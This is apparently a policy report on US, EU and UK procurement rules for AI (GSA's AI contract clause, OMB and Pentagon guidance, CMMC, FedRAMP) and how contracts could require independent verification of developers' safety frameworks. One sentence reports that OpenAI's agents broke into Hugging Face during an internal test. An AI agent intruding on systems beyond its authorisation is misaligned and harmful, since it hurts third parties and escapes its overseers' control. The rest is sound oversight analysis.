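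Inspectors should choose their cases at random, and a clean result shouldn't change the odds of another inspection. Defond and Lennox note that the PCAOB doesn't choose the audits it inspects at random, so the problems it finds may be unrepresentative. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports that clients of smaller audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year may get better audits but pay significantly more. AI developers can afford that. Protecting the inspectors from politics would be harder, since even the PCAOB had to survive an attempt to abolish it in 2025, according to *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation*.

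### Would anyone be left to do the work?

A fair objection to these rules is that they exclude the people who understand frontier models best. Brundage and colleagues say that many such experts own equity in AI companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Some former employees would be willing to sell their shares, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that they usually have to wait before they can.

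The strictest rules could apply only to the people who grade findings and sign the certificate. They should own no shares in any frontier developer, because a shareholder in OpenAI could gain from being too hard on Anthropic. Other experts could help design tests and explain evidence if a public register listed their holdings. If each team needed two specialists without shares, six developers would require 12 specialists. A random draw also requires some spare teams, so perhaps 20 specialists would be enough to start.

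The Gujarat results also suggest that the terms auditors work under matter more than who they are, since the same firms became more honest when the plants could no longer choose them. If the pool is still too small, an agency could therefore relax the ban on equity before giving up random appointment or back-checks.

In a few fields, such as biological weapons, there may be no qualified specialist without shares. A government laboratory could run the tests in those fields. If none is available, the public body could grant the specialist a waiver for one check. The certificate should then name the specialist, the shares and the findings the specialist graded.

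## What do purchasing rules already require of AI suppliers?

A requirement for verified safety frameworks would add to a government's existing purchasing rules. Most of those rules protect the government's data or are meant to keep political bias out of chatbots. The most detailed is a contract clause that GSA wrote in 2026 for purchases of large language models.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

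GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it that spring to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. When companies asked for more time, GSA moved the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of the contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

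The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for AI "capabilities" and banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. It also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under that licence, the system was not allowed to refuse a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the AI.

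The ban on refusals would have conflicted with safety frameworks, because many of the safeguards developers promise in them, such as Anthropic's classifiers, work by refusing requests. Under the draft, the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. But a classifier is separate from the model it protects, so a developer might have had to switch it off for government users. The developer could have replied that the classifier was a legal duty, because California's SB 53 requires it to follow its published framework. That reply would have been weaker if the developer itself called the policy voluntary, as Anthropic does. The draft appeared soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

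GSA issued a second draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). This version would have extended to developers and other companies that had no government contract themselves (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). It would also have let contractors withhold trade secrets from the documents they handed over, and required GSA to give them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

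GSA issued the final text of the clause on 28 September in memo RGO-2026-01. The clause applies to new solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. Because the clause is a class deviation, it stays in effect only until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA had set no dates for that rulemaking by early October.

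| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Any in which a language model will process government data | Those in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data |
| Companies reached besides the main contractor | Any that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
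| Foreign AI | Banned | No ban on foreign components | Preference for US systems, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow two principles | Detailed duties | Reasonable efforts to make answers accurate and objective |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Banned | Licence containing the ban cut back | No known ban |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

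GSA appears to have dropped the ban on refusals. The ban was part of the licence for any lawful purpose, which GSA cut back in June. Legal 500 describes a licence to use the model in the final clause but mentions no rule against refusals. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the fullest news report on the final text, does not mention one either. This is good evidence, but neither source explicitly says that GSA deleted the ban. A developer should check the memo itself, because the clause overrides any conflicting policies or terms of service of the contractor, so a surviving ban would override the developer's safety framework.

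### Who the final clause covers

The clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and when government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agents and document tools among the products covered. The clause would cover an assistant that a federal agency bought to draft letters, because staff would paste the letters into it. It normally would not cover the same assistant if a consulting firm used it privately to write a report for the agency.

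The flow-down may not cover the developer that trained the model, which matters a great deal for safety frameworks. The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but only if they handle government data. Suppose a reseller sells the assistant and a cloud company runs a copy of the model on its own servers. The cloud company handles the letters, so the reseller must pass the clause on to it. The reseller doesn't have to pass the clause on to the developer if the developer never sees any government data.

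Nvidia had argued for this approach. Will reports that its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule makes sense in a clause about protecting data but is wrong for a safety framework, because the company that trained the model wrote the framework and ran the tests. The June draft would have been a better starting point because it named developers as a separate group with its own duties.

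According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause still refers to the four groups from June without defining them, and it is unclear whether GSA will issue new clauses for each. If it does, the clause for developers would be the obvious place for a rule on safety frameworks.

### Notices, tests and suspension

Contractors have seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The same deadline applies to changes that increase bias or make answers less truthful. They must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. An agency can therefore object to a new model before receiving it, but may not learn that an existing model has become less safe until after the change.

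The contractor can report a decline in safety only after recognizing it. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its classifiers, so a customer relying on this notice would have found out just as late. The duty concerns the product, so it probably doesn't cover changes to the developer's written policy. For example, when Anthropic dropped its policy's requirement for a fixed safety margin in testing, the models its customers were using stayed the same.

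The duty to report incidents is narrow too. According to MeriTalk, it covers security incidents that affect a model supplied under the contract and may affect government data. The contractor has 72 hours to report one and must then send daily updates. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Even if the clause had been in force, OpenAI presumably would not have had to tell its government customers.

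Under the clause, the government can check a supplier's claims mainly by testing the model itself. It may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft said agencies would run their own benchmarks on the system as configured for government users, with tools provided by the contractor. Agencies could keep the questions secret, which protects the test but makes it hard for a supplier to show that a test it failed was faulty.

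An agency could use this right to check whether its assistant answers questions about making a pathogen. If the assistant answered them, that would be a serious problem that the developer's paperwork might not reveal. If it refused every question, the agency still wouldn't know whether the same model refused other customers, because the government's copy could have extra filters. GSA would also need specialists to write good questions, and its evaluation work with CAISI may help with that.

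The government can now suspend its use of the model "at any time", whereas the March and June drafts tied suspension to performance problems. If an agency obtained a damning report on a developer's safety practices, it could suspend the model without first proving a breach of contract. But the agency would lose the tool, so it is unlikely to do this casually.

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay to decommission the system, but only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, that is at most $100,000, which would matter to a small reseller but hardly to a frontier developer.

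### Where existing audits fit

Under GSA's clause, independent checks are mainly optional evidence. The main contractor must use its best efforts to vet the subcontractors covered by the flow-down. It can show this with their attestations or with existing material, such as a FedRAMP authorization, an audit report or a certificate. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) says the clause permits this "in appropriate circumstances".

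A signed statement can therefore satisfy the clause as well as an outside audit can, and most suppliers will presumably choose whichever is cheaper. The evidence also needs to show only that the subcontractor can handle government data. A security certificate could show that even if the developer had skipped half of its promised tests for dangerous capabilities. A contractor could include a verifier's report on the safety framework, but has no reason under the clause to commission one.

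Government data must generally stay on agreed premises or within FedRAMP-authorized services, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise. FedRAMP therefore brings independent assessment into many of these contracts, but the assessment covers the cloud service that holds the data.

Contractors must also disclose whether a model has been changed to comply with a foreign government's requirements. A developer that altered its model to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, the closest existing standard for safety frameworks, might have to report this. The clause requires only disclosure, but some suppliers may worry about how the present administration would react, which could discourage developers from meeting the Code.

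### The White House memos

GSA's clause implements parts of two memos from OMB, the White House budget office. The first, M-25-22 from April 2025, covers AI purchasing in general. It tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, prefer American products, and stop vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without explicit consent. Legal 500 notes that GSA's rules on exporting data at the end of a contract reflect the aim of avoiding dependence on one vendor.

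A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to assess the impact of "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The agency does the assessment using information from the supplier. GSA's March draft would have made this explicit by letting agencies request whatever they needed to complete an assessment. The assessment covers what the AI might do in a particular use, such as deciding who gets a benefit, so it would be unlikely to cover how well the developer guards its model weights.

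The second purchasing memo, M-26-04 from December 2025, covers "unbiased" AI and implements President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It normally requires suppliers to provide an acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the rules. According to The Vanguard USA, a supplier that did not train the model may also have to disclose the controls it has added, including classifiers, filters and system prompts (standing instructions to the model).

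A buyer could incidentally learn something about severe risk from these documents, because developers often report their tests for dangerous capabilities in the same documentation that describes the model's general abilities. But the memo asks agencies to judge truthfulness and neutrality, using their own staff. The order behind the memo also tells OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data. That is reasonable for checking whether a chatbot is politically biased, but a verifier of a safety framework would need some of this material.

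The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply its rules to those systems where they can. Yet military and intelligence agencies may have the strongest reasons to worry about an unsafe model.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department turned M-26-04 into contract language in a memo dated 20 October 2026. The memo came from the official in charge of the department's contracting policy, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). It has three attachments, one for each stage of a purchase. The office that needs the AI chooses how much information to request, the solicitation lists the documents bidders must submit, and the contract sets out what happens if the model doesn't comply with the rules.

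The basic documents are much the same as under M-26-04. MeriTalk reports that for riskier uses, officials may also ask about the model's training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. This is the closest the US federal rules described here come to covering the contents of a safety framework. An official could learn which evaluations the developer ran and which filters it uses. But officials would still be judging whether the model is truthful and neutral, so a supplier could answer fully without mentioning biological weapons.

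The department reviews the documents itself. It says it must get enough information to judge whether a model complies, but accepts that the amount will depend on the contractor's role in the supply chain and its relationship with the developer. A reseller with little influence over a large developer may have almost nothing to submit that isn't already public. Military components can also adapt the templates to the complexity and risk of a purchase. Lyskawa (2026) reports a concern that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

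The process for handling violations starts when someone sees a suspect answer from the model. The department then sends the contractor a notice, and the contractor responds. This could work well for bias, which users can see in the answers, but it would not work for most breaches of a safety framework. A user's chat doesn't show that a test was skipped or that a copy of the weights was stolen. For those breaches, the department would need another way to start the process, such as a verifier's finding.

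In sections 1513 and 1533 of the fiscal year 2026 defence law, Congress separately asked the department to work on AI security requirements and model assessment.

### California's attestations

California's *Executive Order N-5-26* covers more relevant information than the federal rules do, because its proposed "certifications" concern a company's policies and safeguards as well as its product. But the order does not mention safety frameworks or call for an independent check of companies' explanations, so state staff would presumably have to judge them.

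As of early December 2026, California is not known to have published or adopted final certifications. Any it adopts will add to an existing disclosure rule. Purchasing guidelines from 2024 require bidders to tell the state when their offer includes generative AI, and require the department buying it to assess the risk. The California department would therefore know that its letter-drafting assistant used a language model, but would learn little about the developer's conduct.

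The state could easily add a line in which the developer attests that it follows its safety framework. For a large developer, this would mostly repeat a duty under SB 53. The attestation would be more useful if it covered a voluntary policy that SB 53 might not, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or if it came from a developer too small for the law's main duties to apply. Even then, the person signing might not know about a lapse.

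The explanation may be more useful than the signature. If the state asked which tests a developer had run, on which model version and when, a purchasing officer could compare the answer with the published framework. This would catch a missed deadline or an outdated test, but not a false answer.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's model contract clauses for AI are optional for public buyers. A network of buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. They come in a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used to decide on welfare benefits, and a lighter version for other systems.

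Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements. These duties follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the clauses mainly turn legal duties into contractual ones that the buyer can enforce.

The clauses also provide for audits by the buyer or someone acting on its behalf, so a city government could send in an outside specialist. None of the American rules described here clearly provides for this. The specialist would check the system the city had bought, and the city would have to pay for the work or negotiate who pays. If the supplier was a reseller, its contract with the city would not by itself give the specialist access to the developer's files.

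An assistant that only drafts letters would probably not be high-risk under the Act, so the buyer would normally use the lighter version of the model contract clauses. The developer of the assistant's underlying AI model might still have to write a safety framework under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose AI, but the clauses don't make the sale depend on a check of that framework.

Britain relies mostly on guidance. The Cabinet Office's procurement policy note on AI, reissued in February 2025, suggests questions buyers can ask about whether a bidder used AI to write its bid or will use it to deliver the service, and advises proportionate checks on the answers. This helps departments that may not realise they are buying AI, but does little for those that want evidence about the developer.

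In September 2025, the British government also published a plan for third-party assurance. It proposed bringing together a group of organizations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan could ease the shortage of qualified verifiers, but it does not require departments to buy only from suppliers that a verifier has checked.

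### How far each rule goes

In the table, "attestation" includes documents and answers that a supplier prepares about its own product. "Testing by the buyer" means the buyer runs or inspects the AI itself.

| Rule | Attestation | Testing by the buyer | Independent verification | Reaches the developer's safety framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Yes | Yes, automated tests | Optional evidence about subcontractors | No, only notices of weaker guardrails |
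| M-25-22 | Yes | Yes, as part of choosing and monitoring products | Not required | No |
| M-26-04 | Yes | Possible but not central | Not required | No, though model documents may report some of the same tests |
| Defense Department guidance | Yes | Possible but not central | Not required | Indirectly, through questions about evaluations and safeguards |
| California's N-5-26 | Yes, once adopted | Not specified | Not required | Not yet, but the list of topics is open |
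| EU model clauses | Yes | Yes, through an audit | Possible if the buyer sends an outside auditor | No, they cover the system bought |
| UK purchasing guidance | Yes | Left to the buyer | Not required | No |
| UK assurance plan | No | No | Supports future verifiers | No |

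## What happened when security checks became a condition of defence and cloud contracts?

The US government has twice made outside security checks part of its contracting, for defence suppliers and for cloud services. The defence scheme, CMMC, took almost six years to reach its first contracts, and the Defense Department suspended CMMC's outside assessments four months before they were due to become standard. The cloud scheme, FedRAMP, has run for more than a decade, but it was so slow and expensive that the General Services Administration began to redesign it in 2025.

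### From attestation to certification

CMMC mostly protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings that are not secret but would help an adversary. Since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors that hold CUI to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. These include rules on who can log in to a system, how the company monitors it and how it responds to an attack. For years, the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied.

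In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently. That audit turned Schoemaker against attestation. Later cases against three companies, all of which settled, suggest that some contractors were far from compliant. Government assessors gave one Alabama company, LOGZONE, a score of minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a seller of compliance software. The Justice Department alleged that two related firms, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, had lacked required security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

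In its defence law for fiscal year 2020, passed in late 2019, Congress required the Department of Defense to develop a cybersecurity framework for suppliers. The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. CMMC added few security requirements because its main purpose was to check that contractors met the existing ones.

Suppliers objected to the first version's complexity and to the cost of outside assessments. Small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the supplier base, were especially worried. The department announced a simpler version in November 2021. It did not finish the program rule until October 2024 or the matching contract rule until September 2025, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts on 10 November 2025.

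### Who checks whom

The revised scheme has three levels. At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies.

| Level | What the contractor holds | Security requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor itself |
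| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | A Defense Department assessment centre, every three years |

The office that needs the work chooses the CMMC level, and the contracting officer states it in the solicitation. A bidder must have the required status by the time of award.

The outside assessors at Level 2 are private companies. The Cyber AB, a private body, accredits or authorizes them under a contract that costs the department nothing. Before a company can start assessing, the department's assessment centre must confirm that the company's own systems meet the Level 2 requirements. A separate organization trains and certifies the individual assessors. This used to be a subsidiary of The Cyber AB, but in December 2025 The Cyber AB announced that it was transferring the role to ISACA, a professional association. The person leading an assessment needs at least five years' experience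 in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

The private assessor, rather than an official, issues the Level 2 certificate, so Frank Kendall's objection that judging who may bid is a job for government did not prevail. A contractor can appeal the result, and The Cyber AB decides appeals that the contractor and the assessor can't resolve.

The scheme also has rules for contractors that narrowly fall short. USFCR's *Federal Cybersecurity Requirements*, a guide from a contracting adviser, explains that a Level 1 contractor must meet every requirement and cannot postpone any. At Level 2, the program rule allows a conditional certificate if the contractor scores at least 88 out of 110, and the contractor then has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps. But it generally can't postpone the most heavily weighted requirements, whatever its total score. A conditional certificate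 for small lapses in protecting model weights would work similarly.

### Suspended before it became standard

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessments. By March 2026, some Navy, Air Force and Army solicitations had CMMC requirements, and some of those solicitations called for outside assessment. Phase 2 would have required Level 2 certificates for applicable contracts from 10 November 2026. Level 3 certificates would have followed in 2027, and full coverage in 2028.

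MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department suspended Phase 2 and the later phases on 13 July 2026. As a result, nothing new took effect in November. A 3 September memo made the suspension binding on contracting officers. They may ask for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2 but may not require a private assessment at Level 2 or a government one at Level 3. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* adds that officials must remove the prohibited requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, and the department still does some assessments itself, but in most cases it has gone back to relying on contractors' self-assessments.

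The department gave cost as one reason. In 2021 it had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. By 2026 it was citing Small Business Administration figures of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The founder of a five-person company told a House subcommittee in November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and fixing any problems.

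These figures probably measure different things. The department's estimate covers the assessment, while the larger ones appear to include much of the work of meeting the requirements. If the two Small Business Administration figures are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. Most of the cost would then come from security work that contractors already had to do, and some had presumably saved money by not doing it.

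The other reason was a shortage of assessors. The department relies on about 200,000 companies. Secureframe counted 103 authorized assessment organizations and 1,074 contractors with a Level 2 certificate in March 2026. Many of the 200,000 companies don't handle CUI and would never need a certificate. But if a third needed one, each assessment organization would have to complete about four assessments a week to cover them all within three years.

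GAO had warned in March that the department had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials replied that they could waive the requirement, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

### What the review has found so far

The department set up a task force and gave it 60 days to review CMMC. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, promised to publish the task force's report but declined to name its members, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The task force asked for public comments and received about 1,100. Davies said that more than half the respondents favoured putting CMMC on hold and reforming it to some degree.

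The department asked, among other things, how it could make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. The Cyber AB replied that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that the defence industry had already tried self-attestation without success. The Cyber AB would lose much of its role if outside assessment ended, but the inspector general's findings support its claim that self-attestation had failed.

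Unclear marking of CUI was a large part of the problem. Small contractors told Congress that they often have to secure an entire package of data because nobody has said which part is sensitive. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of the five-person company testified that the task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. If so, the government could have avoided much of the expense by specifying which data needed protection before it required assessments.

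Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. As of early December, the department has set no known date for resuming outside assessments.

Some large contractors have kept their own requirements. Before the suspension, an L3Harris missile business had told suppliers that receive CUI to send proof of certification by 30 July if the main contract required certification. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip a risk questionnaire if they report a Level 2 assessment, even a self-assessment. In a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% had not decided.

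Main contractors in AI would find it much harder to make their suppliers get certified. Lockheed Martin can replace a small machine shop that refuses, but a reseller that tried to impose the same condition on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably lose the right to sell the model.

### FedRAMP and its redesign

The government created FedRAMP in 2011, when agencies were repeating each other's security reviews of the same cloud services. A cloud provider documents how it meets a set of controls, more than 300 for a typical service that handles sensitive data. An accredited private assessor tests the controls and writes a report. An agency official then reads the report and authorizes the service if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

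Other agencies can reuse the file. Since 2022 the law has required them to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, although each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. The provider also has to keep showing that it is secure. Under the traditional process, it submits monthly scans for known weaknesses and has a new outside assessment every year.

The sharing works only after somebody has paid for the first authorization. A new provider normally needed an agency to sponsor it, and agencies had little reason to take on that work for a product they had not used. GAO reported in January 2024 that providers and agencies had put the cost of an authorization at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, partly because they counted costs differently. Even after an agency had approved a service, the provider could wait more than a year for the FedRAMP office's final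 review.

Although FedRAMP was supposed to be compulsory, 15 of 24 agencies admitted in a GAO survey published in December 2019 that they did not always use it, and one was using 90 cloud services without a FedRAMP authorization. Agencies might not follow an AI rule much more consistently if they could ignore it without consequence.

GSA announced the redesign, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description with automated evidence of how the provider has set up its systems, and providers in the first pilot did not need a sponsor. That summer GSA said it had authorized more than 100 services since the fiscal year began, over twice as many as in all of the previous year, and that the wait for a final review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks.

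These are GSA's own figures, and the redesign can't explain most of the improvement. The pilot had barely started to produce authorizations by then, so most of the increase must have come through the old process as the office cleared its backlog. The figures also measure only how fast the office worked, not whether the quicker reviews missed more problems.

Automated evidence would also suit the parts of a safety framework that computers can monitor, such as access to model weights, but it would not help much in judging whether the framework is adequate.

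### Did either scheme improve security?

There is no known published study comparing break-ins at CMMC-certified contractors with break-ins at similar uncertified contractors, and no known comparable study of FedRAMP. The existing evidence is mostly about whether companies met requirements.

Each of the 1,074 certificates means that an outsider found that a contractor had all or nearly all of the required controls. The inspector general had previously shown that contractors often didn't. Some of the certified companies probably improved their security to pass, but others may already have been secure and sought a certificate early because they knew they would pass.

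Redspin's survey is weaker evidence, because Redspin sells CMMC assessments and the answers are opinions. Three-quarters of respondents saw value in Level 2 certification beyond eligibility for contracts. Of those, 58.3% mentioned better security, or about 44% of all respondents. The survey also found that 20.3% had paused spending on certification, as MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports, while at least three-quarters had left each category of general cybersecurity spending unchanged. Perhaps these companies would have protected themselves without the requirement, or perhaps the suspension is too recent to have affected their budgets.

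Davies told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment shows a company's position at one point in time. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that she also thinks CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack. A contractor could protect its drawings well and still be unable to build anything after an attack on its machines. That is a fair criticism of what CMMC covers, but a poor argument for returning to self-assessment, which covers the same requirements without an outside assessor.

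FedRAMP authorization has not prevented every serious breach. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials in Microsoft's cloud service, which agencies were using under a FedRAMP authorization. A federal review board later called the intrusion preventable and recommended that FedRAMP be able to specially review authorized services after serious incidents. Nobody knows how many other breaches the scheme prevented, so this one can't show that it does no good. But the breach does support letting an AI developer's certificate lapse after a serious incident.

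The department could have produced better evidence by comparing cyber incidents at contractors that had to be certified early with those at similar contractors that had to be certified later. A phased start would have made this possible, since contractors that handle sensitive defence information already have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The comparison would have had to account for certified companies being better at noticing intrusions. In 2021 GAO recommended measures of CMMC's results, and it says the department adopted the recommendation, but no published results are known. The suspension has made such a comparison harder. The Gujarat experiment measured pollution as well as auditors' honesty, and nobody has done an equivalent study of contractors' security.

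### Congress extends the model to AI

In the defence law for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the department to do something similar for AI. Section 1513 calls for a framework for the physical and cyber security of AI that the department buys, covering source code, model weights, and the methods and data used to develop the system. The department must then write the framework into its contracting rules and CMMC.

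The framework must address risks such as poisoned training data, tampering and accidental exposure of data. The strictest requirements are for the highly capable systems that attackers would most want, and should match the protections for national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the department must also weigh the benefits of each new requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

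This would cover one part of a safety framework, the security of model weights, better than any federal purchasing rule now does. A developer could comply in full without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. The section applies to companies that make agreements with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI, so a developer whose model reaches the military only through a reseller might argue that it isn't covered, unless the final contract rules require contractors to pass the requirements on to their suppliers.

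Section 1513 also relies on CMMC to check compliance. When Congress passed the section, outside assessment was about to spread through the defence industry. If the department adds the AI requirements to CMMC as it stands in late 2026, it can ask developers only for self-assessments. The law sets no deadline for the framework. It required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026, but no public copy is known, and it is unclear whether the department delivered the report. CMMC was suspended four weeks after that date, so any timetable in the report would probably need revising.

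Section 1533 is broader and sets up a team from across the department to write an assessment framework for developing and buying AI, due in June 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists what the framework will include: performance standards for models, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI. The testing procedures could cover dangerous capabilities. The summary doesn't mention checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy, or a role for an independent verifier.

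Section 6601, a less prominent provision, may be just as useful. It requires the director of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. A verifier could use that guidance as the standard for protecting model weights against the strongest attackers, so a purchasing agency would not have to write one.

Congress has not settled what to do about CMMC. The House passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July, which calls for a briefing on how CMMC affects small businesses. The Senate's version would offer small businesses and new suppliers grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments. Its $50 million total would cover only 500 grants of the maximum size. A procedural vote on the Senate bill failed on 14 July, and no final law is known as of early December.

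### Which lessons carry over to safety frameworks

CMMC's history is evidence against relying on attestation. Contracts bound contractors to a clear list of requirements, and many contractors still fell short. AI developers' promises are vaguer and harder for a buyer to check, so there is little reason to expect attestation to work better for them. However, large AI developers attract far more attention from journalists and researchers than makers of aircraft parts do, which may keep them somewhat more careful.

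A rule that told developers to have "relevant systems" verified would likely cause the same confusion as the rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI). Some developers would include every experimental model to be safe, at great expense, while others would include only the model in the contract.

FedRAMP shows that many agencies can share one expensive assessment, but a rule for AI should not depend on a sponsoring agency as FedRAMP does. If the first agency to buy from a developer had to organize the check, every agency would have a reason to wait for another to go first. Having a public body appoint the verifier and collect the fee would avoid this problem and help keep the verifier independent.

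Some of the problems that delayed CMMC would matter much less for AI, because a rule on frontier developers would cover only a few large companies. A start-up selling software built on another company's model would have a stronger objection to paying for verification, so the duty should fall on the developer that trained the model.

The biggest difference is that CMMC had a settled standard. NIST wrote the 110 requirements, contractors had worked under them for years before CMMC began, and two competent assessors should usually agree on whether a company requires a second form of identification at login. For checking whether an AI developer adheres to its commitments, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own framework. Since the developer can rewrite that framework, an agency would need to specify in the contract which version applies, or at least have the right to reject a weaker version.

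There is no equivalent of the NIST document for judging whether a safety framework is adequate, so a pass-or-fail certificate would create paperwork like CMMC's without the agreed requirements that made CMMC's results meaningful.

A certification scheme can fall behind even when it uses a settled standard. NIST published a new version of its 110-requirement document in May 2024, and CMMC was still using the old one in the autumn of 2026. Officials at The Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year once the rules were final. That delay is tolerable for passwords and access lists, but a test of a model's hacking ability could be useless by the time assessors were trained to use it. For the same reason, CMMC's three-year certificates would last far too long for AI.

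The department had spent years putting outside assessment into regulations, but it needed only a memo in July and a binding instruction in September to suspend the requirement in contracts. Contractors that had already paid for certificates lost some of the advantage they had bought, and assessment firms that had hired staff lost expected work. AI verifiers may therefore hesitate to hire for a rule that the next official could suspend. An agency could reassure them by committing to pay for a minimum number of checks, whatever happened to the rule.

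## How could a contract rule make verification binding?

A verifier's certificate gains legal force when an agency may not sign, pay for or renew a contract without it. An agency can impose this requirement in several ways, which differ in how soon they can take effect, how easily a bidder can challenge them, and what the agency can do if the developer changes its safety practices after the sale.

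### Five routes

| Route | What it can enforce | How fast an agency can adopt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility requirement | Shuts out any bidder whose model has no certificate at award | Weeks for one purchase, months or years across government | No hold on the developer after award |
| Scored factor | Gives verified bidders extra points | Weeks | An unverified bidder can still win on price |
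| Signed certification | Makes a false statement punishable | Months or more for a government-wide form | Depends on the supplier's word |
| Contract clause | Notice, suspension and termination throughout the contract | Weeks by class deviation, often years by full rulemaking | Binds the contractor, which may not be the developer |
| Approved-supplier list | One decision to add or remove a supplier covers every buyer | Months | One mistake also affects every buyer |

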